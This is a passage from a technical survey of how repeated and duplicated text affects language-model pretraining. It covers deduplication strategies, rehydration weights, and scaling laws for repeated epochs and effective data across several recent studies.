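In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues tested whether repetition also harms what a model learns from the rest of its data. They repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, and kept the other 90% unique. An 800-million-parameter model trained this way did only about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Repetition especially weakened the model's ability to copy from earlier in its prompt and its induction heads, the components that find an earlier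 occurrence of the current text and predict the text that followed it.

Those models all trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and most of the models were also trained on smaller and larger budgets, between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter.

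In every run with repetition, 90% of the $T$ training tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a pool of documents that each appeared $R$ times. The pool therefore contained

$$D_r \approx \frac{0.1\,T}{R}$$

tokens. Raising $R$ makes the pool smaller but leaves the total amount of repeated text unchanged, so the experiment isolates the effect of concentrating the same amount of repetition on fewer documents.

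At every model size, the loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate repeat count. It peaked for the 34-million-parameter model when a pool of about 50,000 tokens was repeated 1,400 times, and for the 344-million-parameter model when a pool of about 4.5 million tokens was repeated 155 times. Training length had little effect on where the peak fell.

At its peak, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. To express this as a cost, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the standard runs without repetition:

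$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}$$

where $C$ is the computation used. On this curve, the largest model should reach a loss of about 2.93, and its worst run with repetition reached about 3.00. A run without repetition could reach 3.00 with 67% of the computation, so repetition wasted about a third of it. The waste was 19% for the smallest model and 26% for one with 153 million parameters. If the repeated tokens had simply taught the model nothing, the waste would have been about 10%. Most of the damage to the largest model must therefore come from the way repetition affected learning from the other 90% of the text.

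Across all the runs, the most harmful repeat count fell with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-0.96}$, and the most harmful pool grew as $N^{1.84}$. Doubling both parameters and tokens makes the most harmful pool about 3.6 times as large. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, the pool grows as $C^{0.93}$, slightly slower than computation $C$, although they write that it grows faster.

These fits can't hold for much larger models. Extending them gives a worst repeat count of about 8 at 7 billion parameters and about 1, or no repetition at all, at 62 billion. It is safer to conclude that a larger model may suffer from moderate repetition that a smaller one tolerates.

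A similar peak appears in ordinary linear regression, so it need not come from anything peculiar to language models. Suppose that a learner sees $m$ features of each example, while hidden features also affect the answer. Over many different examples, the effects of the hidden features mostly cancel out. Copies of one example share the same hidden features, so their effects add up instead. If some examples appear once and others $r$ times, the expected test error is

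$$\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\left[1+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(G^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)\,G^{-1}\right)\right],\qquad G=C_u+rC_d$$

where $\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ is the size of the hidden effect, and the matrices $C_u$ and $C_d$ summarize the visible features of the unique and repeated examples. Repetition multiplies an example's weight in the fit by $r$ but multiplies the variance it contributes by $r^2$.

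A rough calculation with this formula produces the peak. It assumes 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples, 1,000 additional training rows of repeats, and a hidden effect of size 1. Without the repeated rows, the limited amount of data adds about 0.011 to the test error. Filling those rows with 500 examples used twice each barely changes this figure, because no example has much extra weight. Filling them with ten examples used 100 times each raises it to about 0.037. Using one example 1,000 times raises it to only about 0.019, because a single example can distort the fit in only one direction, however often it appears. Similarly, a language model might memorize a tiny pool with little harm and treat a large, lightly repeated pool almost like new text.

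The evidence is stronger for the existence of a peak than for its height. Each setting had a single training run, the largest model was trained on only one budget, and the one-third figure depends on a curve fitted to six points. The peaks were also often broad. Each run repeated all the documents in its pool equally often, whereas a real corpus contains clusters of duplicates of every size.

### Copying as a sign of quality

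Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating across all of FineWeb helped less than they had expected. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, removing any document with a near-copy in a snapshot they had already processed. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of these tokens did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

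They then trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication. The other used text that had been discarded, which came to 171 billion tokens after deduplication within that snapshot alone. The model trained on the discarded text was better. The surviving pages had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting, probably because good pages tend to stay online or get copied and so appear in later snapshots too, while pages that never reappear are more often junk.

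Removing duplicates can lower the average quality of a corpus. Suppose a crawl contains 100 good pages that each appear ten times and 1,000 poor pages that each appear once. Half of the 2,000 documents are good. If a developer keeps one copy of every page, 100 of the remaining 1,100 documents are good, or about 9%.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better, and a model trained on the result matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues then tried four lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. These removed 72% to 85% of the remaining tokens, and all four made the model worse. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

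These trials were too small to measure the full harm from repetition, as a simulation by the same team illustrates. It used 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each, so every document had 100 copies, and the team drew random samples of different sizes. The table gives the expected result for such a corpus.

| Tokens in the sample | Documents with no other copy in the sample | Average copies of a sampled document |
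|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 1.0 |
| 28 billion | 87% | 1.1 |
| 350 billion | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 trillion | 0.6% | 6 |
| 20 trillion (everything) | 0% | 100 |

FineWeb's filtering trials used 28 billion tokens, and the deduplication trials described above used 350 billion. Even in this extreme case, a model in one of the larger trials would see a document fewer than three times on average, while a model trained on all the data would see it 100 times. Trials of this size mostly test whether much-copied pages should get more weight and barely test the effect of heavy repetition.

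Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They used DCLM-baseline, a strictly filtered corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contains many near-copies. For each experiment, they selected 138 billion tokens in a different way and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

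| Selection method | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy per cluster, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random sample of documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each cluster with seven or more documents | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of each top-ranked document | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The random sample contains under 4% of the corpus, so it rarely includes two copies of the same page. But a page with ten copies is about ten times as likely to be included as a page with one. The sample therefore contains disproportionately many widely copied pages but few duplicates, and it scored 2.7 points higher than the deduplicated sample. Sampling whole clusters preserves the corpus's original level of repetition and did worst by a wide margin. The number of copies was thus a useful sign of a page's quality, even though training on the copies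 did harm.

The fourth method supports the same reading, because it beat the random sample on the 22 tasks despite discarding over 96% of the documents in DCLM-baseline. Copy count works better when combined with another signal. For the last method, Fang and colleagues ranked documents by copy count and by a quality classifier's score, then used the worse of each document's two ranks. Ranking by copy count alone did no better than plain deduplication.

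The size of the gap depends on how similar two documents must be for the program to count them as copies. Fang and colleagues also used the deduplicated DCLM data from Zyda-2, whose MinHash setting catches far fewer moderately similar pairs. Models trained on that deduplicated sample scored only 0.8 points lower on the 22 tasks than those trained on the random one, but still scored just 29.4 on MMLU. With models of 12 billion parameters, the deduplicated sample trailed by 1.7 points on the 22 tasks and 1.5 on MMLU. The MMLU gap may have been much larger at 7 billion parameters partly because those models were close to the point where they begin to do better than guessing.

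A random sample can avoid repeats only while unique text is plentiful. To simulate a shortage, Fang and colleagues first took a 280-billion-token sample of whole clusters and then chose 138 billion tokens from it. Even the most varied selection then had to repeat each document about three times, and it scored 40.4. A selection that repeated the best documents up to five times, and the others progressively less, scored 41.2. This small difference suggests that repeating a good page can help more than adding a poor one.

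Duplication also gets worse as a corpus grows. Near-copies made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-baseline and 83% of one built from 20 times as many crawl files. A developer who tests on a small crawl will therefore see less duplication than the full corpus contains.

### Choosing how many copies to keep

The evidence for and against removing duplicates is compatible if we treat finding copies and deciding how many to keep as separate steps. A developer can find every cluster of duplicates, record its size, reduce it to one document, and then repeat the documents that seem worth repeating.

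Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb2 and then repeated some of the remaining documents, a step they called rehydration. Deduplication alone generally improved their models, but the gain varied widely among the nine test languages, with no clear relation to how much text a language had. To decide what to repeat, they measured how often documents from duplicate clusters of each size failed the quality filters. In French, pages with no copies and the most-copied pages failed more often than average, while pages from clusters of intermediate size failed least. Most of the languages they checked had a similar U-shaped curve, shifted according to the size of the corpus.

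They gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest failure rate, so its documents appear ten times, and a weight of 1 to every size with a failure rate above the overall average. Sizes in between got intermediate weights. For example, if the filters remove 40% of all documents and 25% at the best cluster size, linear interpolation gives a weight of 7 to a size at which the filters remove 30%. Rehydration generally improved the models further, including in languages where deduplication had helped little. Failure rates are only a proxy for the quality of the documents that pass, but training separate models on different cluster sizes produced similar rankings of those sizes.

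*K2-V2* instead uses weights that always rise with the number of copies. Documents from clusters of 2 to 5 appear three times, those from clusters of up to 100 five times, those from clusters of up to 1,000 eight times, and those from larger clusters ten times. The K2 team justifies this by treating how many years a page persists as a sign of quality, although the largest clusters are mostly boilerplate.

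The disagreement over the largest clusters matters little in practice, because documents from clusters of more than 1,000 supplied only about 0.01% of the K2 training mixture after deduplication, even with a weight of 10. The weights for small clusters affect far more text. The K2 team chose these weights by judgement and small preliminary experiments, and the report doesn't compare them with other weights at full scale. The 70-billion-parameter model is evidence that the scheme is workable, but not that it is better than FineWeb2's.

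Whole-document weights can't handle a passage that recurs in otherwise different pages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, divided documents into short passages at line and sentence boundaries and counted each passage across the whole corpus. After ordinary near-copy removal, line-level passages that occurred only once made up 54% of the text, those that occurred two to four times made up 22%, and those that occurred more than 20 times still made up 11%. Among the examples the team examined, the most frequent passages were mainly menus, licences, advertisements and other templates. Less frequent ones were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

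They wanted a rule that would keep most copies of uncommon passages and few copies of very common ones, and they found one in a side effect of searching a corpus in separate parts. Suppose that $C$ copies of a passage fall at random into $N$ parts, and that a copy survives only if it is alone in its part. The expected number of survivors is

$$g(C) = C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With few copies, most are alone and survive. With very many, almost none do. Wang and colleagues apply this formula to counts from the whole corpus, so $N$ no longer has to be a number of physical parts and becomes a setting for how strictly to remove copies. They also keep fewer copies of long passages, which are more likely to be templates or direct copies than short phrases are. For a passage of $\ell$ characters, the number of copies to keep is

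$$\left\lceil 1 + (g(C)-1)\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\ell}{512}\right)\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With their setting of $N = 33.3$, the rule gives these numbers:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept, 100 characters | Kept, 256 characters | Kept, 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

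The program deletes surplus text only in continuous runs of at least 100 characters, which avoids leaving small holes in documents. This also gives rare facts some protection. Outside code, the program replaces all numbers with a placeholder before matching, so two lines that differ only in the population they give count as copies. A single short line of this kind will usually survive, but a long block of them may be deleted.

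Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu. They trained 30-billion-parameter models on about 295 billion tokens from each version of the corpus and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. They began by removing near-copies of whole documents, except in the first and last rows of the table.

| Treatment | Tokens left | Average score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
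| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 | 78.75 |
| Document near-copies only | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 | 77.92 |
| One copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 | 77.36 |
| Suffix arrays, in parts | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 | 78.06 |
| Frequency and length rule | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 | 78.89 |
| Frequency and length rule alone | not given | 52.92 | 78.06 |

The new rule scored 0.76 points higher than keeping one copy of each passage, which is the most informative comparison because both use the same method to find copies. It beat suffix arrays by only 0.11 to 0.13 points, which is too small a difference to mean much without repeated training runs. Removing near-copies of whole documents, the most common treatment, slightly lowered the average, much as it did in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

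Keeping one copy of each passage also gave the lowest score of the six treatments on both tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but it did better than the unchanged corpus on school mathematics problems. The low recall scores would make sense if facts must appear several times before a model learns them, but the differences are small and could be partly chance.

On a corpus of web pages that contain code, the rule removed about 11% of the tokens and raised the average score from 37.98 to 41.40. The only baseline was no deduplication, so another method of removing repeated passages might have done as well.

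Like the FineWeb trials, these experiments used a small sample of a large corpus. The 295 billion training tokens are under 5% of the unchanged corpus, so models trained on that corpus saw far fewer copies than a full pass would contain. A developer who trains on most of a corpus may need to remove more copies than these results suggest. Limiting verbatim memorization will also require removing more, since none of these rules was designed for that purpose.

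### How deduplication changes scaling

Most of these comparisons use one or two sizes of model. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared whole scaling curves. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 versions of a Common Crawl corpus with different filters, levels of deduplication and amounts of rewritten text, and trained more than 2,000 models on them. For each version they fitted

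$$L(N,D) = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is now the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

Duplicates were removed only within each snapshot, the level at which FineWeb had also found a benefit. Exact deduplication reduced the coefficient $B$ from 442 to 157, which lowers the loss at a given amount of data. It also reduced $\beta$ from 0.171 to 0.156, so the loss falls slightly more slowly as data grows. The smaller coefficient has the larger effect at any realistic scale, since the data terms with and without deduplication, taken alone, would become equal only at around $10^{30}$ tokens. The best division of extra computation between parameters and tokens hardly changed.

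Ardalani and colleagues project that training on exactly deduplicated data would take a hundredth of the computation to reach the same loss, although exact deduplication removes just 17% of the data. If near-copies down to a similarity of 0.7 were removed, training would take a tenth of the computation needed after exact deduplication, and a 300th of that needed with no deduplication. Factors of 100 and 10 would multiply to 1,000, not 300, so the figures may come from different points on the curves.

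The projections also extend far beyond the data. The largest models trained on filtered data used at most about $2\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, while the published curves run to about $10^{35}$. That far out, the result depends heavily on the floor $E$. Its fitted value is 0.50 without deduplication and 0.05 with exact deduplication, which would make English text almost perfectly predictable. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted 2.365 on educational web pages, though with a different tokenizer and test set. The QualityPajama results are reasonable evidence that deduplication within snapshots lowers loss, but the hundredfold saving isn't credible as a forecast.

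Deduplication results also bear on the theory that heavy-tailed frequencies determine scaling exponents. Ardalani and colleagues expected deduplication to flatten the head of the token distribution and so lower its Zipf exponent. Instead, the exponent rose from 1.09 to 1.16 after exact deduplication and to 1.39 after near-copies were removed. Across their filtered datasets, the Zipf exponent had almost no correlation with the data exponent $\beta$. This is further evidence that the patterns whose frequencies matter in that theory can't just be words.

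The curves for different filters often crossed, so the version of the corpus that was best for small models was not always best in projections for larger ones. A rule for how many copies to keep could have the same problem, because the number of repeats that does the most harm falls as models grow.

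## What a repeated token is worth, and the value of a corpus

To choose how many copies of a page to keep, developers have to estimate what one more copy is worth. They face the same question about a whole corpus when they have enough compute to train on more tokens than it contains. The question is hard partly because the size of a corpus can be measured in several ways. Raw size counts every token, including copies. The number of unique tokens, $U$, includes each repeated document only once. Effective data is the number of fresh tokens that would bring a model to the same loss in a single pass. Unlike the other two measures, effective data depends on the model and its training as well as the text.

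Even $U$ depends on what counts as a copy. FineWeb's $U$ fell from 20 trillion tokens to 4 trillion when the team removed copies across snapshots as well as within them.

### The stock of public text

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised). They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each, they estimate a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Their median for Common Crawl is 130 trillion. For the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, it is 3,100 trillion, which they estimated from the number of internet users and how much each one writes.

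These are raw sizes, so a news agency story on fifty sites counts fifty times. To estimate how much of the text is useful for training, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They multiplied the result by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 summary by Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives a total of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This total is effective data, which includes the multiplier for repetition, so dividing it by three to five gives about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

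The group expected the largest training sets to reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032. Its original forecast, based on an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The estimate later rose fivefold because carefully filtered web text turned out to be as good as books and papers, and by a further factor of two to five because training for repeated epochs turned out to reduce performance only slightly. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on how much a repeated token is worth.

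### A formula for effective data

The evidence on repeated epochs came from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on parts of C4. Their smallest training sets had 100 million tokens. Text is already scarce in languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, which each have roughly that many tokens left in the OSCAR corpus after filtering.

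Let $R$ be the number of extra epochs, so that two passes through the data make $R = 1$. Their formula for effective data is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeats lose their value. When $R$ is small, each extra epoch adds almost $U$ tokens. As $R$ grows, effective data approaches a ceiling of $U(1 + R^{*})$. To predict the loss, Muennighoff and colleagues put $D_{\text{eff}}$ in place of the number of training tokens in an ordinary scaling law. They also discounted parameters in the same way when a model was too large for its data.

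They estimated $R^{*}$ at about 15. The table applies that value to a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens.

| Epochs | Training tokens | Effective tokens | Value of the last epoch, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 85% |
| 10 | 1,000 billion | 777 billion | 57% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion | 38% |
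| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,489 billion | 8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 billion | 0% |

One of their larger experiments supports the top half of the table. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The common rule that training for four epochs barely raises the loss comes from this result.

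The formula can't predict harm from repetition, because effective data never falls as $R$ rises and so the predicted loss never goes up. Real models eventually overfit and get worse at predicting new text, as some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own models did, including ones trained for 44 epochs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) points out that the fit left out most of the runs that overfitted. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect better safeguards against overfitting to prevent the rise in loss.

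### Adding a penalty

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat repeated tokens as fully useful but add a separate cost for overfitting:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\,[U(1+R)]^{-\beta} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a fitted constant, about 0.023 under standard training. Each extra epoch lowers the term with $B$ and raises the penalty. The penalty grows faster for a larger model or a smaller corpus, so the number of epochs at which the two effects balance depends on the sizes of both.

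The next table uses their fitted constants for a corpus of 200 million unique tokens. It leaves out the parts of the loss that don't depend on the number of epochs.

| Epochs | Data term alone | With penalty, 125 million parameters | With penalty, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 1.29 |

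The smaller model does best at about 14 epochs and the larger one at about 5. After 16 epochs, the larger model has lost most of what it gained from repetition.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the penalty law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, although the runs with repetition stopped at 500 million parameters and 16 epochs. On those runs, it explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. It also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published results better than their own formula did. A version with four fitted constants did better still, and in it each extra epoch does more damage than the one before.

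A law that fits past runs well may still predict new ones poorly, so Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law predicted would be best for a fixed corpus and amount of computation. The table gives each model's size, number of epochs and perplexity, where lower is better. The first law treats repeated tokens as new.

| Unique tokens and computation | Repeats treated as fresh | Effective data | Four-constant penalty law |
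|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, $5\times10^{18}$ operations | 280 million, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million, $1\times10^{19}$ | 390 million, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million, $2\times10^{19}$ | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

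The allocation recommended by the penalty law produced the best model each time, though narrowly in the second row. Between the second and third rows, computation doubles and the corpus stays the same. The older laws' recommendations for using the extra computation made the model worse.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the scaling law that the earlier team used, which came from another group's experiments and explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to those runs, the advice reversed. But Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, on 25 billion unique tokens, and their model beat the one that ordinary scaling laws favoured, despite having 27% fewer parameters.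 That result still stands after the refit, and the test used about 300 times as much computation as the largest one by Lovelace and colleagues. The preference for larger models is therefore well supported for small corpora but less certain for large ones.

Training methods also change the penalty. Weight decay, a standard safeguard against overfitting, shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, $P$ fell from 0.023 to 0.007, a cut of about 70%. Strong weight decay made single-epoch training worse, so it helped only when repetition was heavy enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that it would start to outperform the usual setting at about $3\times10^{18}$ operations. At $10^{19}$, the lowest predicted perplexity was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual setting.

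The constant in the older formula, $R^{*}$, also changes with weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues estimated it at 7.8 with the usual weight decay and 14 with the strong setting. A value of 15 therefore depends on how the model was trained as much as on the text.

### Measuring the value of each epoch

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, for up to 16 epochs on text from Common Crawl. They also trained each size once on various amounts of fresh text. For each run with repetition, they could then look up $U_{\text{eq}}$, the amount of fresh text that gave the same loss, and calculate the value of an average repeated token:

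$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, including repeats. If four epochs on 1 billion tokens work as well as one epoch on 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens are worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, so $\eta$ is 0.8.

A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, whatever the length of training. Values above 1 are probably noise, since the differences in loss at two epochs were close to the smallest the experiment could detect. Later epochs were worth less, especially in short runs. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth nothing or did harm in runs with 5 training tokens per parameter, but it was still worth about 0.65 of a fresh token in runs with 300 per parameter.

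Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. This gives about 4 epochs at 5 tokens per parameter, 5.5 at 20, 8 at 100 and 11 at 300. Model size made almost no difference beyond its effect on this ratio. The half-value point concerns the average of all the repeats, so the last epoch is already worth less than half.

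These values are far lower than the older formula predicts. With $R^{*}$ at 15, the average repeat keeps at least half its value for about 25 epochs. Part of the gap may come from training methods, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. The older fit also left out most overfitted runs. The two results agree about the first few epochs, which matter most in practice.

Chai and Xiong also compared each run with one that used the same number of tokens, all of them fresh. The extra loss from repetition was

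$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

in bits per byte of text, with $N$ counting all parameters. This is the ratio in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, found in separate experiments with a different optimizer. Four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter give a $z$ of about 0.6 and a cost of about 0.01 bits per byte, which is consistent with the four-epoch rule.

Of 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single epoch. No version of the effective-data formula can produce this result if a repeated token's value can't be negative.

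The effect of repeating data depends on more than the number of repeats. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text many times in a row, instead of going through the whole corpus before starting again, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Models also overfitted after fewer epochs on repetitive material. A model with 59 million parameters overfitted badly on program code by 16 epochs, while the same model trained on books showed no rise in loss. A single limit on repeats for a mixed corpus may therefore be too high for its code and too low for its books.

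### Why studies of large models disagree

Some studies find that repetition harms larger models more, while others find that it harms them less. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers held fixed as they increased model size. Chai and Xiong ran a separate experiment for each choice of what to hold fixed.

| Held fixed | Parameters | Result as models grow |
|---|---|---|
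| Unique tokens, $U$ = 1 billion | 127 million to 2 billion | The best number of epochs falls from about 15 to 4 |
| Unique tokens per parameter, $U/N$ = 2.5 | 23 million to 1.2 billion | The best number stays at about 4 |
| Training tokens per parameter, $D/N$ = 20, half of them from a subset used eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | The cost of repetition falls by a third |

The ratio $z$ explains the pattern. With 1 billion unique tokens and three extra epochs, $z$ is 0.3 for a model with 100 million parameters and 3 for one with a billion, so repetition should harm the larger model much more. If the larger model's corpus also grows tenfold, $z$ returns to 0.3 and the disadvantage disappears. Fixing $D/N$ has the same effect, because at a given number of epochs the unique text then grows with the model. The harm even shrinks slightly as the model grows, because token embeddings make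 up a smaller share of a larger model and total parameters therefore grow slightly more slowly than the count used to set the budget.

A developer with one fixed corpus should therefore plan fewer epochs for a larger model, while one who collects more text for each larger model can keep the number about the same. The results for code were similar but less consistent, with the best number of epochs falling from 3.1 to 2.5 at a fixed $U/N$.

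Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that extra unique text lowered the loss more for larger models, in experiments with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Ordinary scaling laws add separate terms for parameters and data, so they predict the same reduction for every model. The same text can therefore be worth more to a developer with a larger model.

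Studies still disagree about how model size and the number of tokens per parameter affect the value of repeats. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and let $R^{*}$ vary with both model size and $U/N$. They found that repeats lose value as either increases. In their fit, at 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition can add at most the equivalent of about 14 times the original corpus for a model with 30 million parameters, but only 4 times for one with 600 million. Chai and Xiong found instead that repeats gain value with more tokens per parameter and that model size hardly matters.

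Chai and Xiong suggest that this conflict comes from how the value of repeats was estimated, and acknowledge that differences in what was held fixed don't explain it. Qin and colleagues inferred the value from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data. When Chai and Xiong inferred values from a fitted law on their own runs, the trend vanished. But Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay, up to 1.6, and repeats may behave differently under strong weight decay. Nobody has run both methods on the same well-tuned models.

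### Unlimited computation

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed corpus if computation were unlimited. They cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold, so developers may increasingly be limited by data rather than computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

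With the usual settings, more computation soon stopped helping. Too many epochs raised the loss, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay together for each size. The two largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and only eight epochs. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, following

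$$L \approx 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. On this curve, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Ensembles of smaller models did better than that limit. To make an ensemble, developers train several models separately on the same text, with different random starting points, and combine their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to bring the loss below 3.43. One theory is that many patterns in text have several usable clues, and each model tends to learn only some of them.

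Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size would reach a loss that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. By that estimate, 200 million tokens used this way are worth about a billion used the usual way. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. The factor of 5.17 comes from extending curves to infinity from a few points, so it is less certain than the comparisons between actual models.

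Xu and colleagues found another way to improve on strong weight decay, by training each model on normal text and, at the same time, on a version with some words randomly hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Qin and colleagues had another model paraphrase each document up to 16 times. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrases could add more than plain repetition for models under about 50 million parameters, and less for those above about 190 million. All these gains come from the same original text, so effective data can't be a property of a corpus alone.

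The experiments cover a narrow range of sizes.

| Source | Parameters | Unique tokens | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 10 million to 8.7 billion | 100 million to 178 billion | 0.1 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion for the fit, up to 5 billion in tests | 50 million to 6 billion | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Chai and Xiong | 14 million to 2 billion | Mostly up to about 26 billion | None |
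| Qin and colleagues | 14 million to 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | Mostly 200 million | Usually 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | Tuned for each model |

The larger *Olmo 3* model has 32 billion parameters, far outside this range. The general pattern, in which early repeats have little downside and later ones can do harm, is much better supported than any particular constant.

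### Quality against uniqueness

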